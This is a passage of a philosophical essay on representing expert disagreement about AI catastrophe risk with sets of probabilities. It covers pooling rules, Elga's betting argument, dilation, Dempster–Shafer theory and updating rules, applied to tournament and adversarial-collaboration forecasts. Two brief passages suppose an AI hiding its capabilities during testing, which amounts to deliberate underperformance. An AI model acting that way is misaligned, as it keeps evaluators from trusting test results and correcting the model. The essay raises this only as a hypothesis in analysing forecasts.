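Someone who adopted the average would see growth as a serious warning sign, although neither group does. Elkin and Wheeler think such a person is irrational. In the weather example, the forecasters would pay for news of the coin toss to help them predict rain. If they still insisted that the coin was irrelevant, a gambler could offer them bets that look fair by one set of their numbers but lose money by the other.

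A good reply is that growth is evidence about which group to believe. Suppose you start by giving each group a 50% chance of being right about everything. The concerned group thought growth 2.5 times as likely as the skeptics did, so if growth happens, you should raise the concerned group's chance of being right to 71%. The risk then comes to 17.9%, as in the table.

Elkin and Wheeler accept that discovering a disagreement can sometimes make one question relevant to another. For example, if you and a peer disagree about the contents of two urns but both know the contents are the same, a ball drawn from one urn becomes strong evidence about the other. The AI case is less clear, because being right about growth may be only weak evidence of being right about extinction. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk. Averaging the two groups'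 probabilities therefore assumes a connection that neither group assumed and that the data hardly support. An outsider can avoid that assumption by keeping a set of probabilities.

This also affects which set to use. Adding every weighted average of the two groups' probability functions would leave the range at 0.12% to 20%, but would introduce functions for which growth is a warning sign. Levi requires sets to include these averages, while Elkin and Wheeler allow people to leave them out.

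A set of probabilities also preserves preferences that everyone shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a result about groups whose members differ in both probabilities and values. If such a group acts on a single probability function and a single scale of values that are not just one member's own, it can prefer an option that every member considers worse.

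The most familiar argument for using sets of probabilities comes from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, each blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. With a set, blue's probability can range from zero to two-thirds, and people may prefer bets whose chances they know.

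Some economists dispute this explanation and think people are just wary of bets that someone may have rigged. Even if the explanation is right, the width of a set doesn't measure how little evidence there is, because conflicting evidence can also make a set wide. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave you with as wide a range as no witnesses. A range from 0.12% to 20% could therefore reflect a shortage of evidence about AI or plenty of conflicting evidence.

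### Treating the forecasts as data

A Bayesian might say that a wide credal set is unnecessary. An outsider can treat each forecast as evidence and estimate how likely the skeptics were to say 0.12%, and the concerned group 20%, if a catastrophe is coming and if it isn't. Combining those estimates with a prior gives a single probability of catastrophe.

The difficulty is that they could lead to almost any number. *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others* proposes a convenient rule, which is to multiply your own prior odds by the odds of everyone you learn from. An outsider who starts at 50% would get:

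1 × (1 ÷ 4) × (1 ÷ 832) = 1 ÷ 3,328, or about 0.03%

This is lower than either group's median. The rule treats every forecast below 50% as separate evidence against a catastrophe, so even the concerned group's 20% lowers the result. Suppose instead that the outsider and both groups all started at 1%. The concerned group's move to 20% is then strong evidence for a catastrophe, and the same method gives 2.9%, almost a hundred times as much.

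Both calculations assume that the two groups had independent evidence. The groups had exchanged arguments for eight weeks, so their evidence overlapped, but nobody knows by how much. According to the post that proposes the rule, it is mostly unclear when the rule's assumptions hold.

A simpler approach is to give each group a weight, such as 50%, and accept that the weight is partly a guess. Its advantage over a bare set is that the weights can change with evidence about which group is more reliable. Supporters of sets reply that getting a precise answer from an arbitrary weight doesn't make the weight less arbitrary. That's true, but their choice of which probability functions to include can be just as arbitrary.

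### Two bets and a sure $5

People can also use a credal set to decide how to bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if event H happens, and the set's probabilities for H range from 0.12% to 20%. On Elkin and Wheeler's account, you should pay at most 12 cents for the ticket and sell it for no less than $20. At any price in between, you would neither buy nor sell.

Elga, who also defends equal weight, argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) that nobody who is perfectly rational would have such a gap. He imagines offering two bets, one right after the other, to someone who knows both are coming and cares only about money. The table adapts his numbers to the range of 0.12% to 20%.

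| | If H happens | If H doesn't happen | Average gain at 0.12% | Average gain at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | −$95 | +$10 | +$9.87 | −$11 |
| Bet B | +$100 | −$5 | −$4.87 | +$16 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Anyone with a single probability for H will take at least one bet, because Bet A looks good at any probability below about 9.5% and Bet B looks good at any probability above about 4.8%. For someone with the credal set, each bet is good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so turning down both seems permissible. But that person would then miss the certain $5 from taking both bets.

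Elga considers several rules that might prevent this. You could value every bet at the midpoint of your range, but then your evidence would determine exact betting odds, and you would have little reason to object to an exact probability. You could drop the probability functions that disagree with what you just did, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident that it will rain. Or you could require yourself to accept Bet B if you have refused Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered you Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

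In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against one rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case, as long as the people who follow it think ahead. Such a person knows that if they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, because its worst average result is a loss of $4.87, and they will end up with nothing. They also know that if they accept Bet A, they will accept Bet B, because that guarantees them $5. So they accept both.

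This rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant, which would be a serious drawback for a government deciding whether to fund research on AI risk.

Other philosophers reject Elga's premise. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) goes further and treats our intuitions about choices over time as evidence for imprecise probabilities. Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets, and he saw no obligation to use the same probability function for two separate decisions.

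The argument still has supporters. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it to dismiss the worry that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another. That worry depends on imprecise probabilities.

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person could not have imprecise probabilities, but he allows that sets of probabilities might guide people with limited abilities. An outsider who keeps both 0.12% and 20% because they can't work out which is closer to the truth may be in that position. For them, the sure $5 is mainly a reason to consider related decisions together.

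Scoring ranges of probabilities is also a practical problem. The tournament's proper scoring rule rewarded people for reporting the single probability they believed. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. The institute therefore couldn't reward people in the same way for reporting honest ranges.

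### When learning widens the range

In 2010, the philosopher Roger White raised another objection, based on an effect called dilation. Sometimes a credal set gets wider when you learn something, and you can know beforehand that it will get wider whatever you learn.

In one thought experiment, you have a fair coin and a statement you know so little about that your set of probabilities for it runs from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows whether the statement is true writes the statement on one label and its negation on another, then sticks the true label on heads and the false one on tails. Before the toss, your probability for heads is exactly 50%.

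The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Since you give the statement 10% to 90%, you must now give heads 10% to 90% as well. The range would have been the same if the opposite had been facing up. Looking at the fair coin was therefore certain to move you from a precise 50% for heads to a very wide range, even though the label you saw seems uninformative.

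White thinks this is absurd. It also seems to break the rule that today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts you expect to hold later. Philosophers call a version of this rule the Reflection Principle. If you know that your forecast will soon be a range of 10% to 90%, it is strange to forecast 50% now.

But every function in the set obeys the rule. The function that gives the statement 90% will give heads 90% if the statement lands facing up, and 10% if its opposite does. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 50%. The problem appears only when you look at the range as a whole, because the range doesn't show that each function moves in opposite directions depending on which label lands facing up.

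James Joyce, who has defended imprecise probabilities, replies that the wider range is correct. Before you looked, you had good evidence about heads because you knew the coin was fair. Afterwards, whether it landed heads depends entirely on a statement you know almost nothing about, and your opinion should reflect that. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this reply isn't enough, because Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle. Supporters of the account therefore need a convincing reason to give up the principle.

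Dilation looks less absurd when people disagree about what evidence means. The collaboration's participants disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would be a good or a bad sign. Suppose two participants put the risk at 10% and give such growth a 50% chance. One would raise the estimate to 15% if the growth happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't, and the other would do the opposite. They agree now, but one will end up at 5% and the other at 15% whether or not the growth happens.

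A credal set made from their opinions has zero width today and is certain to widen. That seems right, because the two already disagree about what growth would mean, even though they currently estimate the same risk. Dilation can't happen if every probability function in the set treats the evidence as irrelevant. Dilation is therefore a reason to be careful with evidence whose meaning is disputed and to doubt that a narrow range always reflects real agreement, but it is a weaker reason to give up sets.

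### From "they did not converge" to "stay wide"

Even if credal sets are a reasonable way to represent uncertainty, failed debates may not be a good reason to use a wide one. A geologist could spend eight weeks debating someone who believes the Earth is 6,000 years old. They could exchange reading lists, talk by video every fortnight and learn to summarise each other's arguments, without either changing their mind. Nobody would conclude that an outsider should treat both ages as plausible.

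Stubbornness and reasonable disagreement can look much the same from outside. Suppose, using invented figures, that debate leaves people in disagreement 90% of the time when both sides are reasonable but start from different priors, and 95% of the time when one side is badly mistaken and won't admit it. A failed debate would then be very slight evidence of a stubborn mistake. Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations, so another failure isn't very surprising.

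The collaboration ruled out some explanations for the disagreement. An outsider can no longer discount the skeptics' 0.12% forecast as uninformed, but one of the groups may still have misjudged the arguments it heard.

The geologist's case differs because there is plenty of evidence, independent of the debate, about who is right. For AI risk, such evidence is scarce, and the tournament's resolved questions justify only a modest shift towards the experts' view of extinction. The scarcity of evidence is a stronger reason for keeping both views than the two groups' failure to converge, and it would apply even if they had never met.

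The same reasoning would have applied if everyone had ended the project at 2%. A narrower set would make sense if the skeptics had found a flaw in the case for AI risk, or if the concerned group had produced convincing new evidence. But people also change their estimates because they are tired, want to be agreeable or, like one of the skeptics, assume that the majority knows best. Agreement reached for those reasons adds no knowledge about AI, so it would give an outsider no reason to narrow the set.

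The failure to converge also can't show how wide the set should be. The organisers' recruitment cut-offs were 1% and 10%, and the odds at those probabilities already differ by a factor of 11. If the organisers had recruited people at 2% and 5% instead, those people might have been just as hard to move, but the final gap would have been much smaller.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to both ends of the range. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a government needs to be able to justify a probability to the people who will be burdened by policies based on it. They see three ways to do that and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

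- Past frequencies work for car accidents, because insurers have records of many similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has ever happened.
- A reliable theory can make up for missing records. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by studying thousands of small impacts and calculating how much energy it would take to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of AI progress and how governments will respond to it.
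- A forecaster's personal judgment might deserve trust because of a good record. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and even a long record reveals very little about how well someone judges tiny probabilities.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another does too, but never reports a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would get the better score, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

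This argument is strong at the bottom of the range, because no realistic record could show whether people who say 0.12% should be saying 0.001%. It is much weaker at the top. If someone gave a 20% chance to each of 20 unrelated events and none of them happened, that would be surprising, because by their own estimates it had only about a 1% chance. We can't check a 20% forecast of AI catastrophe this way because there aren't 20 comparable events, so the problem at the top is again the lack of past cases.

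Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the spread of forecasts in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high overall, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If they had to trust one group, they would choose the superforecasters, because they think domain experts forecast worse. Leech and Yagudin's review found little robust evidence for this claim.

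If no method supports any particular number, the natural credal set runs from nearly zero to nearly one, which makes it almost uninformative. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't act as if they had such a set. They oppose restrictions on AI development and expect such restrictions to increase the risk. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

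One reader replied that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The essay's answer is that only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates. That principle about government is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the numbers. If the credal set extends almost to one, a government that prepared for the worst case would adopt the strictest precautions available. To avoid that result, even someone who distrusts all the forecasts needs either a different decision rule or a reason to put the upper limit well below one.

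## Choosing the endpoints and revising them

A credal set for AI risk needs a lower and an upper limit, and there are several candidates for each in the two studies. The upper limit can be anywhere from less than ten times the lower limit to more than a million times it, depending on whose forecasts are included.

| Forecasts in the set | Event by 2100 | Lowest | Highest | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
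| Tournament, medians of superforecasters and AI experts | Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 0.9 |
| Collaboration, final medians of the two groups | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Collaboration, all 22 final forecasts | Existential catastrophe | 0.0001% | 55% | 6.1 |

In the narrowest of these sets, the highest odds are eight times the lowest. In the widest, they are 1.2 million times the lowest.

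The studies asked about different events, and the collaboration's organisers picked people for their disagreement, which partly explains its width of 2.3. The tournament's width of 0.9 understates the disagreement because it leaves out differences within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' extinction forecasts alone ran from 0.25% to 12%, a width of 1.7.

Disagreement within the groups also accounts for most of the 6.1 powers of ten. In the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list, the skeptics' final numbers span 4.3 powers of ten and the concerned group's span 1.7. The groups don't overlap, but the most worried skeptic ended at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%. On this scale, that skeptic is much closer to everyone in the concerned group than to the two skeptics who ended at one in a million.

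### Which forecasts to include

Including everyone's probability in the set avoids having to decide whose opinion counts. But the set's width then depends on the one or two most extreme people, and recruiting more participants can never narrow it.

The collaboration shows how unstable this is. The forecasts initially ran from one in a billion to 65%, a width of 9.3 powers of ten. By the end, the width was 6.1. Correcting a typing error removed one power of ten. The skeptic who moved from one in 100 million to one in a million, mostly without learning anything new about AI, accounted for two more. The most worried participant accounted for the remaining 0.2 by moving from 65% to 55%. The range of opinion shrank by a factor of more than a thousand, although the typical skeptic and the typical concerned participant hardly moved.

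An obvious remedy is to drop the same number of forecasts from each end.

| Dropped from each end | Lowest left | Highest left | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 55% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 35% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 20% | 2.3 |

Dropping a second forecast from each end narrows the range by 2.4 powers of ten, because two skeptics share the lowest number and the low end doesn't move until both are dropped. Someone who chose the cut-off after seeing the forecasts could get almost any width they liked, so the cut-off should be fixed beforehand.

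Dropping the five lowest and five highest forecasts gives the same limits as using the two group medians. Each group has 11 members, and every skeptic's final forecast was below every concerned participant's, so the skeptics' median is the sixth-lowest of the 22 forecasts and the concerned group's median is the sixth-highest. Using the medians to represent both groups therefore also discards the ten most extreme forecasts.

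Another drawback of medians is that a group's medians on different questions may not fit together into one probability function, and a credal set is made of whole probability functions. In the ten-minute version of the crux about METR's findings, the concerned group's medians were a 40% chance of the finding, a 20% risk of catastrophe if it happened and a 12% risk if it didn't. Together these imply an overall risk of 15.2% (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 12%), but the group's median for the overall risk was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. Using actual participants' complete forecasts avoids most of this problem.

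It also helps with the question of whether to include the values between 0.12% and 20%. Adding them doesn't change the width, but it can change which choices look reasonable. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units. A moderate precaution costs 1 unit and prevents 60% of the risk, and a strict one costs 5 units and prevents 90%. These are the expected total costs:

| Risk of catastrophe | Do nothing | Moderate precaution | Strict precaution |
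| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12% | 0.12 | 1.05 | 5.01 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 9 | 7 |

Doing nothing is best if the probability is 0.12%, and a strict precaution is best if it is 20%. Levi thought a rational person should choose only among options that are best by at least one probability function in the set. If the set contains only these two probabilities, his rule excludes the moderate precaution, which is best at neither. If the set also includes the values in between, the moderate precaution is acceptable because it is best at some of them.

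That seems a good reason to fill the gap, since few people think the risk must be either 0.12% or 20%. Mixing the two groups' functions would fill it with opinions that nobody holds, including some in which economic growth is a warning sign. But ten participants' final forecasts fell strictly between the two medians, so those forecasts can fill the gap instead.

### Pooling the two medians

Someone who needs a single number can pool 0.12% and 20%. The plain average is 10.1%. The geometric mean of the odds, which comes from multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, is much lower:

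√((1 ÷ 832) × (1 ÷ 4)) ≈ 1 ÷ 58, or a probability of about 1.7%

If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 5%, it is worth taking under the average but not under the geometric mean. The choice of rule matters much less for the tournament's medians, which have an average of 1.7% and a geometric mean of 1.1%.

The average is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the groups is right and that each is equally likely to be. It is also less sensitive than the geometric mean to very small forecasts. Replacing the skeptics' 0.12% with one in a million leaves the average at about 10% but lowers the geometric mean from 1.7% to 0.05%. For all 22 final forecasts, the average is 11.9% and the geometric mean is 1.2%. If the one-in-a-billion typing error had remained in the data, it alone would have lowered the geometric mean to 0.9%.

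This is a serious weakness because nobody can check how accurate such tiny forecasts are. The average has the opposite bias. It stays almost the same whichever of the skeptics' forecasts below 1% you use.

Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of odds to combine two people's probabilities for a crux. They argue that probabilities behave "more multiplicative than additive", and note that the pooled chances of an event happening and not happening still add up to 100%, though this is also true of the plain average. A more distinctive advantage is that if everyone agrees some news multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, pooling the forecasts and then updating gives the same result as updating each group's forecast and then pooling.

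| | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool, then update | 53% | 15% |
| Update, then pool | 36% | 15% |

With the plain average, a committee would reach a different answer depending on whether the news came before or after its meeting. Supporters of averaging rightly reply that the answers will agree if the weights change with the news too. If such news is ten times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise, the concerned group, which thinks catastrophe is more likely, must also have expected the news more. In this example, it would have thought the news about 2.8 times as likely as the skeptics did. An outsider who started with equal weights should now give the concerned group 73% of the weight, which makes the new average 53%.

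The right rule depends on the purpose. The average suits someone who wants to know which group to believe and is willing to revise the weights. The geometric mean suits someone who sees every forecast as an imperfect reading of the same evidence, provided they first check the lowest numbers for mistakes.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Both rules use a forecast of 20% as given. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that such a number combines things policymakers need to know separately. His proposal draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical alternative to ordinary probability.

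Lohn illustrates it with a die on which you have seen three of the six sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Your evidence supports a star on one side in six, or about 17%, which Lohn calls your degree of belief. The evidence also rules out a star on two sides, so the plausibility of a star is four in six, or 67%. If someone asked for a probability, you might look at the three visible sides and say one in three.

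For AI, each expert would divide 100% into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the evidence for, and plausibility is everything except the evidence against. The probability uses only the part that isn't ignorance:

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

Lohn applies this to the collaboration's starting medians, 0.1% and 25%, which differ by a factor of 250. He shows that the two groups could have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe.

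| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this version, the groups agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows.

Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, and it probably doesn't describe the real groups. He points out that the concerned participants were impressed by the extinction of less intelligent species, which suggests they saw more evidence for catastrophe than the skeptics did. A group that gave six arguments for a high risk is also unlikely to think it has evidence on only 0.2% of the question. The organisers never asked participants about their ignorance, so nobody can work out their real figures.

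A set built from two point forecasts contains only the disagreement between the groups and leaves out how unsure each group may be about its own number. In the example, if we treat belief and plausibility as the limits of a range, the skeptics' range alone would be 3.3 powers of ten wide and the concerned group's would be 6.1. Lohn warns that this reading isn't always valid, especially after combining experts who conflict.

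Combining experts is the weakest part of the proposal, because the result depends so much on the method. Lohn demonstrates this with two invented experts, and the same happens with the collaboration's final medians:

- Assign everything except the 0.12% and the 20% to ignorance. The combined belief in catastrophe is then 20.1%, and its plausibility is 100%.
- Assign the remainder to evidence against catastrophe, and use Dempster's rule, which throws out the cases where the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest. Belief and plausibility are then both 0.03%.
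- Make the same assignment but use Yager's rule, which counts the contradictions as ignorance. Belief is then 0.02%, and plausibility is 20.1%.

All three methods assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which it wasn't after eight weeks of discussion. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is the same as the geometric mean of odds when there is no ignorance and only two outcomes. He says it has "external Bayesianity", which he explains as getting the same result whatever order you combine the experts in. Plain averaging has that property too. Statisticians normally use "external Bayesianity" for the property in the table above, where it doesn't matter whether you pool or update first.

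Lohn also acknowledges that the combination rules can give paradoxical results. Experts giving belief and plausibility estimates must still put numbers on things that nobody can measure, and they have had less practice with these estimates than with probabilities. He thinks the estimates may turn out to be less accurate than probabilities, or more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the claim itself. His main aim is clearer communication. He would keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

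Lohn reports that the collaboration's researchers are now willing to try other frameworks as well, and that in their 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis* they call for giving these frameworks more weight, including the techniques he describes. Asking the two extra questions would have taken the collaboration very little effort, and the answers could have shown whether the skeptics based their low estimates on strong evidence of safety or on a lack of evidence of danger.

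### When everyone agrees what the evidence means

New evidence should change the set's endpoints. The standard rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to update each probability function in the set separately. The rule removes a function only if that function had assigned the evidence zero probability.

If everyone agrees that a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by ten, as in the earlier example, the limits rise to 1.2% and 71% and the width stays at 2.3. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would lower the limits to 0.012% and 2.4%, again without changing the width.

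A set doesn't have to narrow to be useful, though. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1%, it is in doubt when the set runs from 0.12% to 20% and clearly justified when the set runs from 1.2% to 71%. The decision depends on whether both limits are on the same side of 1%. The table shows how many times the evidence must multiply or divide the odds to get them there.

| Set | Multiply the odds to put all of it above 1% | Divide the odds to put all of it below 1% |
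| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38% to 3% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.12% to 20% | 8.4 | 25 |
| 0.0001% to 55% | 10,100 | 121 |

Evidence that settles the question for the group medians may thus barely narrow a set that includes every participant's probability. It is hard to imagine all 22 participants agreeing, before an actual catastrophe, that a finding multiplies the odds by 10,000.

### When the views made different predictions

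Under the standard rule, a set narrows only if its members react differently to the evidence. For example, a positive finding on the METR crux would raise the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1% and leave the concerned group's median at 25%, so the width would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. A negative result, which can come only at the end of 2030, would leave the width at almost 2.5.

The standard rule makes no use of how well each group predicted the result. The skeptics gave a positive result a 1% chance and the concerned group gave it 25%, so it is 25 times as likely under the concerned view. A negative result is only 1.3 times as likely under the skeptical view (99% ÷ 75%). An outsider who initially trusted the groups equally should be 96% sure of the concerned group's view after a positive result, but only 57% sure of the skeptics' view after a negative one.

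Several rules revise a credal set, which has no weights to adjust, by dropping members that predicted badly. In *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, Cattaneo proposes dropping every member that gave the evidence less than a fixed fraction of the highest probability any member gave it. If the fraction is one tenth, a positive METR finding would eliminate the skeptics' median, because 1% is less than a tenth of 25%. Only 25% would remain in the set. A negative finding would eliminate no members.

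The choice of one tenth is arbitrary, and a fraction of one thirtieth would have kept the skeptics. The most extreme version, a rule by Gilboa and Schmeidler described in *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009), keeps only the functions that gave the evidence the highest probability. That rule would drop the concerned group after a negative result, even though 1.3 to 1 is very weak evidence. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) develops another rule between the standard one and Gilboa and Schmeidler's, in which the shape of the set also affects which functions are kept.

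The result is very different if the set contains individuals instead of medians. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the highest forecast for the METR finding was 60%, so the cut-off would be 6%. That would remove at least eight of the 11 skeptics and at least one participant from the concerned group, who gave the finding 3%. Blake, the skeptic who gave it 15%, would stay and would now put the risk at 0.22%. Xander, from the concerned group, would also stay, with a risk estimate of about 45%. The set would still be at least 2.6 powers of ten wide, more than the current gap between the group medians.

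The rule would also remove some of the people whose estimates the finding would change most. Gus gave the finding a 3.5% chance, and it would raise Gus's risk estimate from 0.5% to 5%. Kim gave it a 0.1% chance and would go from 0.02% to 5%. The rule would drop both because the finding would surprise them, but it would keep Blake, who would barely react. Ume, from the concerned group, gave the finding exactly 6% and would narrowly stay in. Ume's risk estimate would fall from 60% to 3%, because Ume thinks an AI with these abilities would show them openly only if it were already aligned.

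Cattaneo acknowledges another problem, which is that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Suppose two views gave these probabilities to two unrelated events, and both events happen:

| | First event | Second event | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View X | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| View Y | 60% | 8% | 4.8% |

If news of the first event arrives first, the one-tenth rule drops X, leaving only Y when the second event happens. If the news arrives in the opposite order, the rule drops Y and keeps X. If both arrive together, the rule keeps both views because they did about equally well overall. Cattaneo's solution is to keep a record of how well each view has predicted everything so far. In practice, a view should be set aside instead of deleted, so that it can come back if its later predictions are good.

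Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, are more critical. They compare Cattaneo's rule with the standard one and a third approach, Calibration, and conclude that anyone willing to accept the drawbacks of Cattaneo's rule would do better with Calibration. They test such methods on simulated players who bet on coins of unknown bias after seeing a growing number of tosses. So far no player has beaten an ordinary Bayesian with a single, open-minded prior, who has done better than players using imprecise probabilities or Dempster–Shafer theory.

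This is decent evidence about repeated bets of that kind. It is less relevant to AI catastrophe, because nobody can observe repeated outcomes. The simulated Bayesian does well because the data soon make its starting assumption unimportant, but the starting assumptions of the collaboration's groups still matter.

### Sets too wide to learn

The strongest reason to drop some views is that evidence may not change a very wide set at all, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. For example, if a set contains every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises every number in it. But 0.1% becomes about 1%, 0.01% becomes about 0.1%, and so on without end, so the set still contains every probability between 0% and 100%. The same would be true after any amount of such evidence.

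A set's range of probabilities can stay just as wide after new evidence, even when every member of the set learns reasonably. In *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, the philosopher Bradley considers the set of all beta distributions, a common family of prior opinions about an unknown frequency. Each prior is equivalent to having already seen some imaginary results. Suppose you draw 100 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and all are red. Someone who had imagined one red ball and one black one would now be 99% sure that the next will be red. Someone who had imagined one red and a million black ones would give it about 0.01%. Both have learned from the draws, but the set also includes priors equivalent to imagining a billion black balls, a trillion, and so on without limit, so its range stays where it started.

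Philosophers disagree about how much inertia matters. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) summarises three reactions. Peter Walley accepts inertia as a natural result of starting with no opinion at all. Susanna Rinard denies that a completely imprecise set represents a possible state of mind, so the problem shouldn't come up. Aron Vallinder thinks inertia is widespread under some interpretations of imprecise probabilities. The paper treats inertia as a defect and tries to fix it by adding a second level of confidence about which members of the set are better models.

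Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, finds another problem with inertia. It can leave two people with different beliefs even though they have the same evidence and have thought of the same possibilities, just because one thought of a new possibility before seeing the evidence and the other afterwards.

Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that many imprecise opinions avoid the problem. One way is to limit how strongly members of the set can resist new evidence. An example in Cattaneo's paper gives each member just one imaginary result, split in any proportion between success and failure. The probability of success then ranges from 0% to 100% before any trials, and from 70% to 80% after seven successes in nine trials.

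But Cattaneo shows that the lower limit falls back to zero if there is any chance, however small, that someone recorded a result wrongly. Some members of the set put the chance of success so close to zero that seven recording errors become the more likely explanation. Those members also made the reported results extremely unlikely, so his rule drops them. With a cut-off of one hundredth and a 1% error rate, the lower limit returns to about 70%.

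A similar thing could happen with AI. If a credal set includes the view of someone so sure of safety that they would blame every alarming test result on a flaw in the test, no test can raise the set's lower limit much. Someone equally sure of doom could keep the upper limit high by dismissing every good result as a sign that the AI was hiding its abilities.

Evidence of reasonable strength moves both limits of the set from 0.12% to 20%, so that set doesn't suffer from inertia. Distrusting all the forecasts leads to a set from nearly zero to nearly one, which does. The set of all 22 forecasts is in between. Evidence can move it in theory, but it would take the 10,000-fold evidence in the earlier table to justify even a precaution with a 1% threshold.

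### Grounds for dropping a view

Gus and Kim's cases show that a rule based only on predictions is too crude. It is better to look at why a view is in the set and whether that reason still holds.

The clearest reason to revise a forecast is that it contradicts itself. In the collaboration, the organisers checked 647 sets of crux forecasts and asked people to revise any that were contradictory. They dropped six sets that were still contradictory afterwards, and seven that were possible but implied that catastrophe would be either certain or impossible if the crux did not happen. They removed only the forecasts on the affected crux and kept the participant's other answers, which seems right. Four of the 13 dropped sets were about whether superforecasters would change their minds, the crux that ranked highest for the skeptics, so even a small amount of cleaning can affect an important result.

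A forecast should also be removed from the set if the person misread the question or mistyped the answer. The skeptic who misunderstood what counts as a collapse had at first answered a different question, so the new forecast should replace the old one. Forecasts of extinction and forecasts of existential catastrophe also answer different questions, so a set shouldn't mix them.

Sometimes a view rests on a claim that turns out to be false. The concerned participant, for example, found that they had been too pessimistic about the fate of other human species. Someone who keeps the same probability after losing the main premise of their argument needs to give a new reason for it. This also applies to a superforecaster who gave a low probability in 2022 because they thought AI progress was mostly hype.

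Failed predictions justify dropping a view only if there are enough of them and they are independent. This is easy to misjudge, as the tournament's AI results show. If those results count 65 to 1 against the superforecasters' view, the one-tenth rule would drop it, but at the more realistic 3 to 1 it would stay. If a negative METR finding counts 1.3 to 1 against the concerned group's view, it would take nine such independent results to drop that view under the same rule.

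Being in the minority is not a reason to drop a view, especially when the organisers chose how many people to recruit for each side. The skeptic who doubled a forecast because most other forecasts were higher was partly responding to that choice.

This also counts against dropping a fixed number of forecasts from each end, which excludes people simply for being far from everyone else. Dropping forecasts this way is a reasonable safeguard against typing errors when nobody can check each forecast, but in a study with 22 participants who wrote down their reasons, it is better to check. If the two skeptics at one in a million can't explain why their number isn't one in ten thousand, the lower limit should rise for that reason, and the participant at 55% should have to pass the same test.
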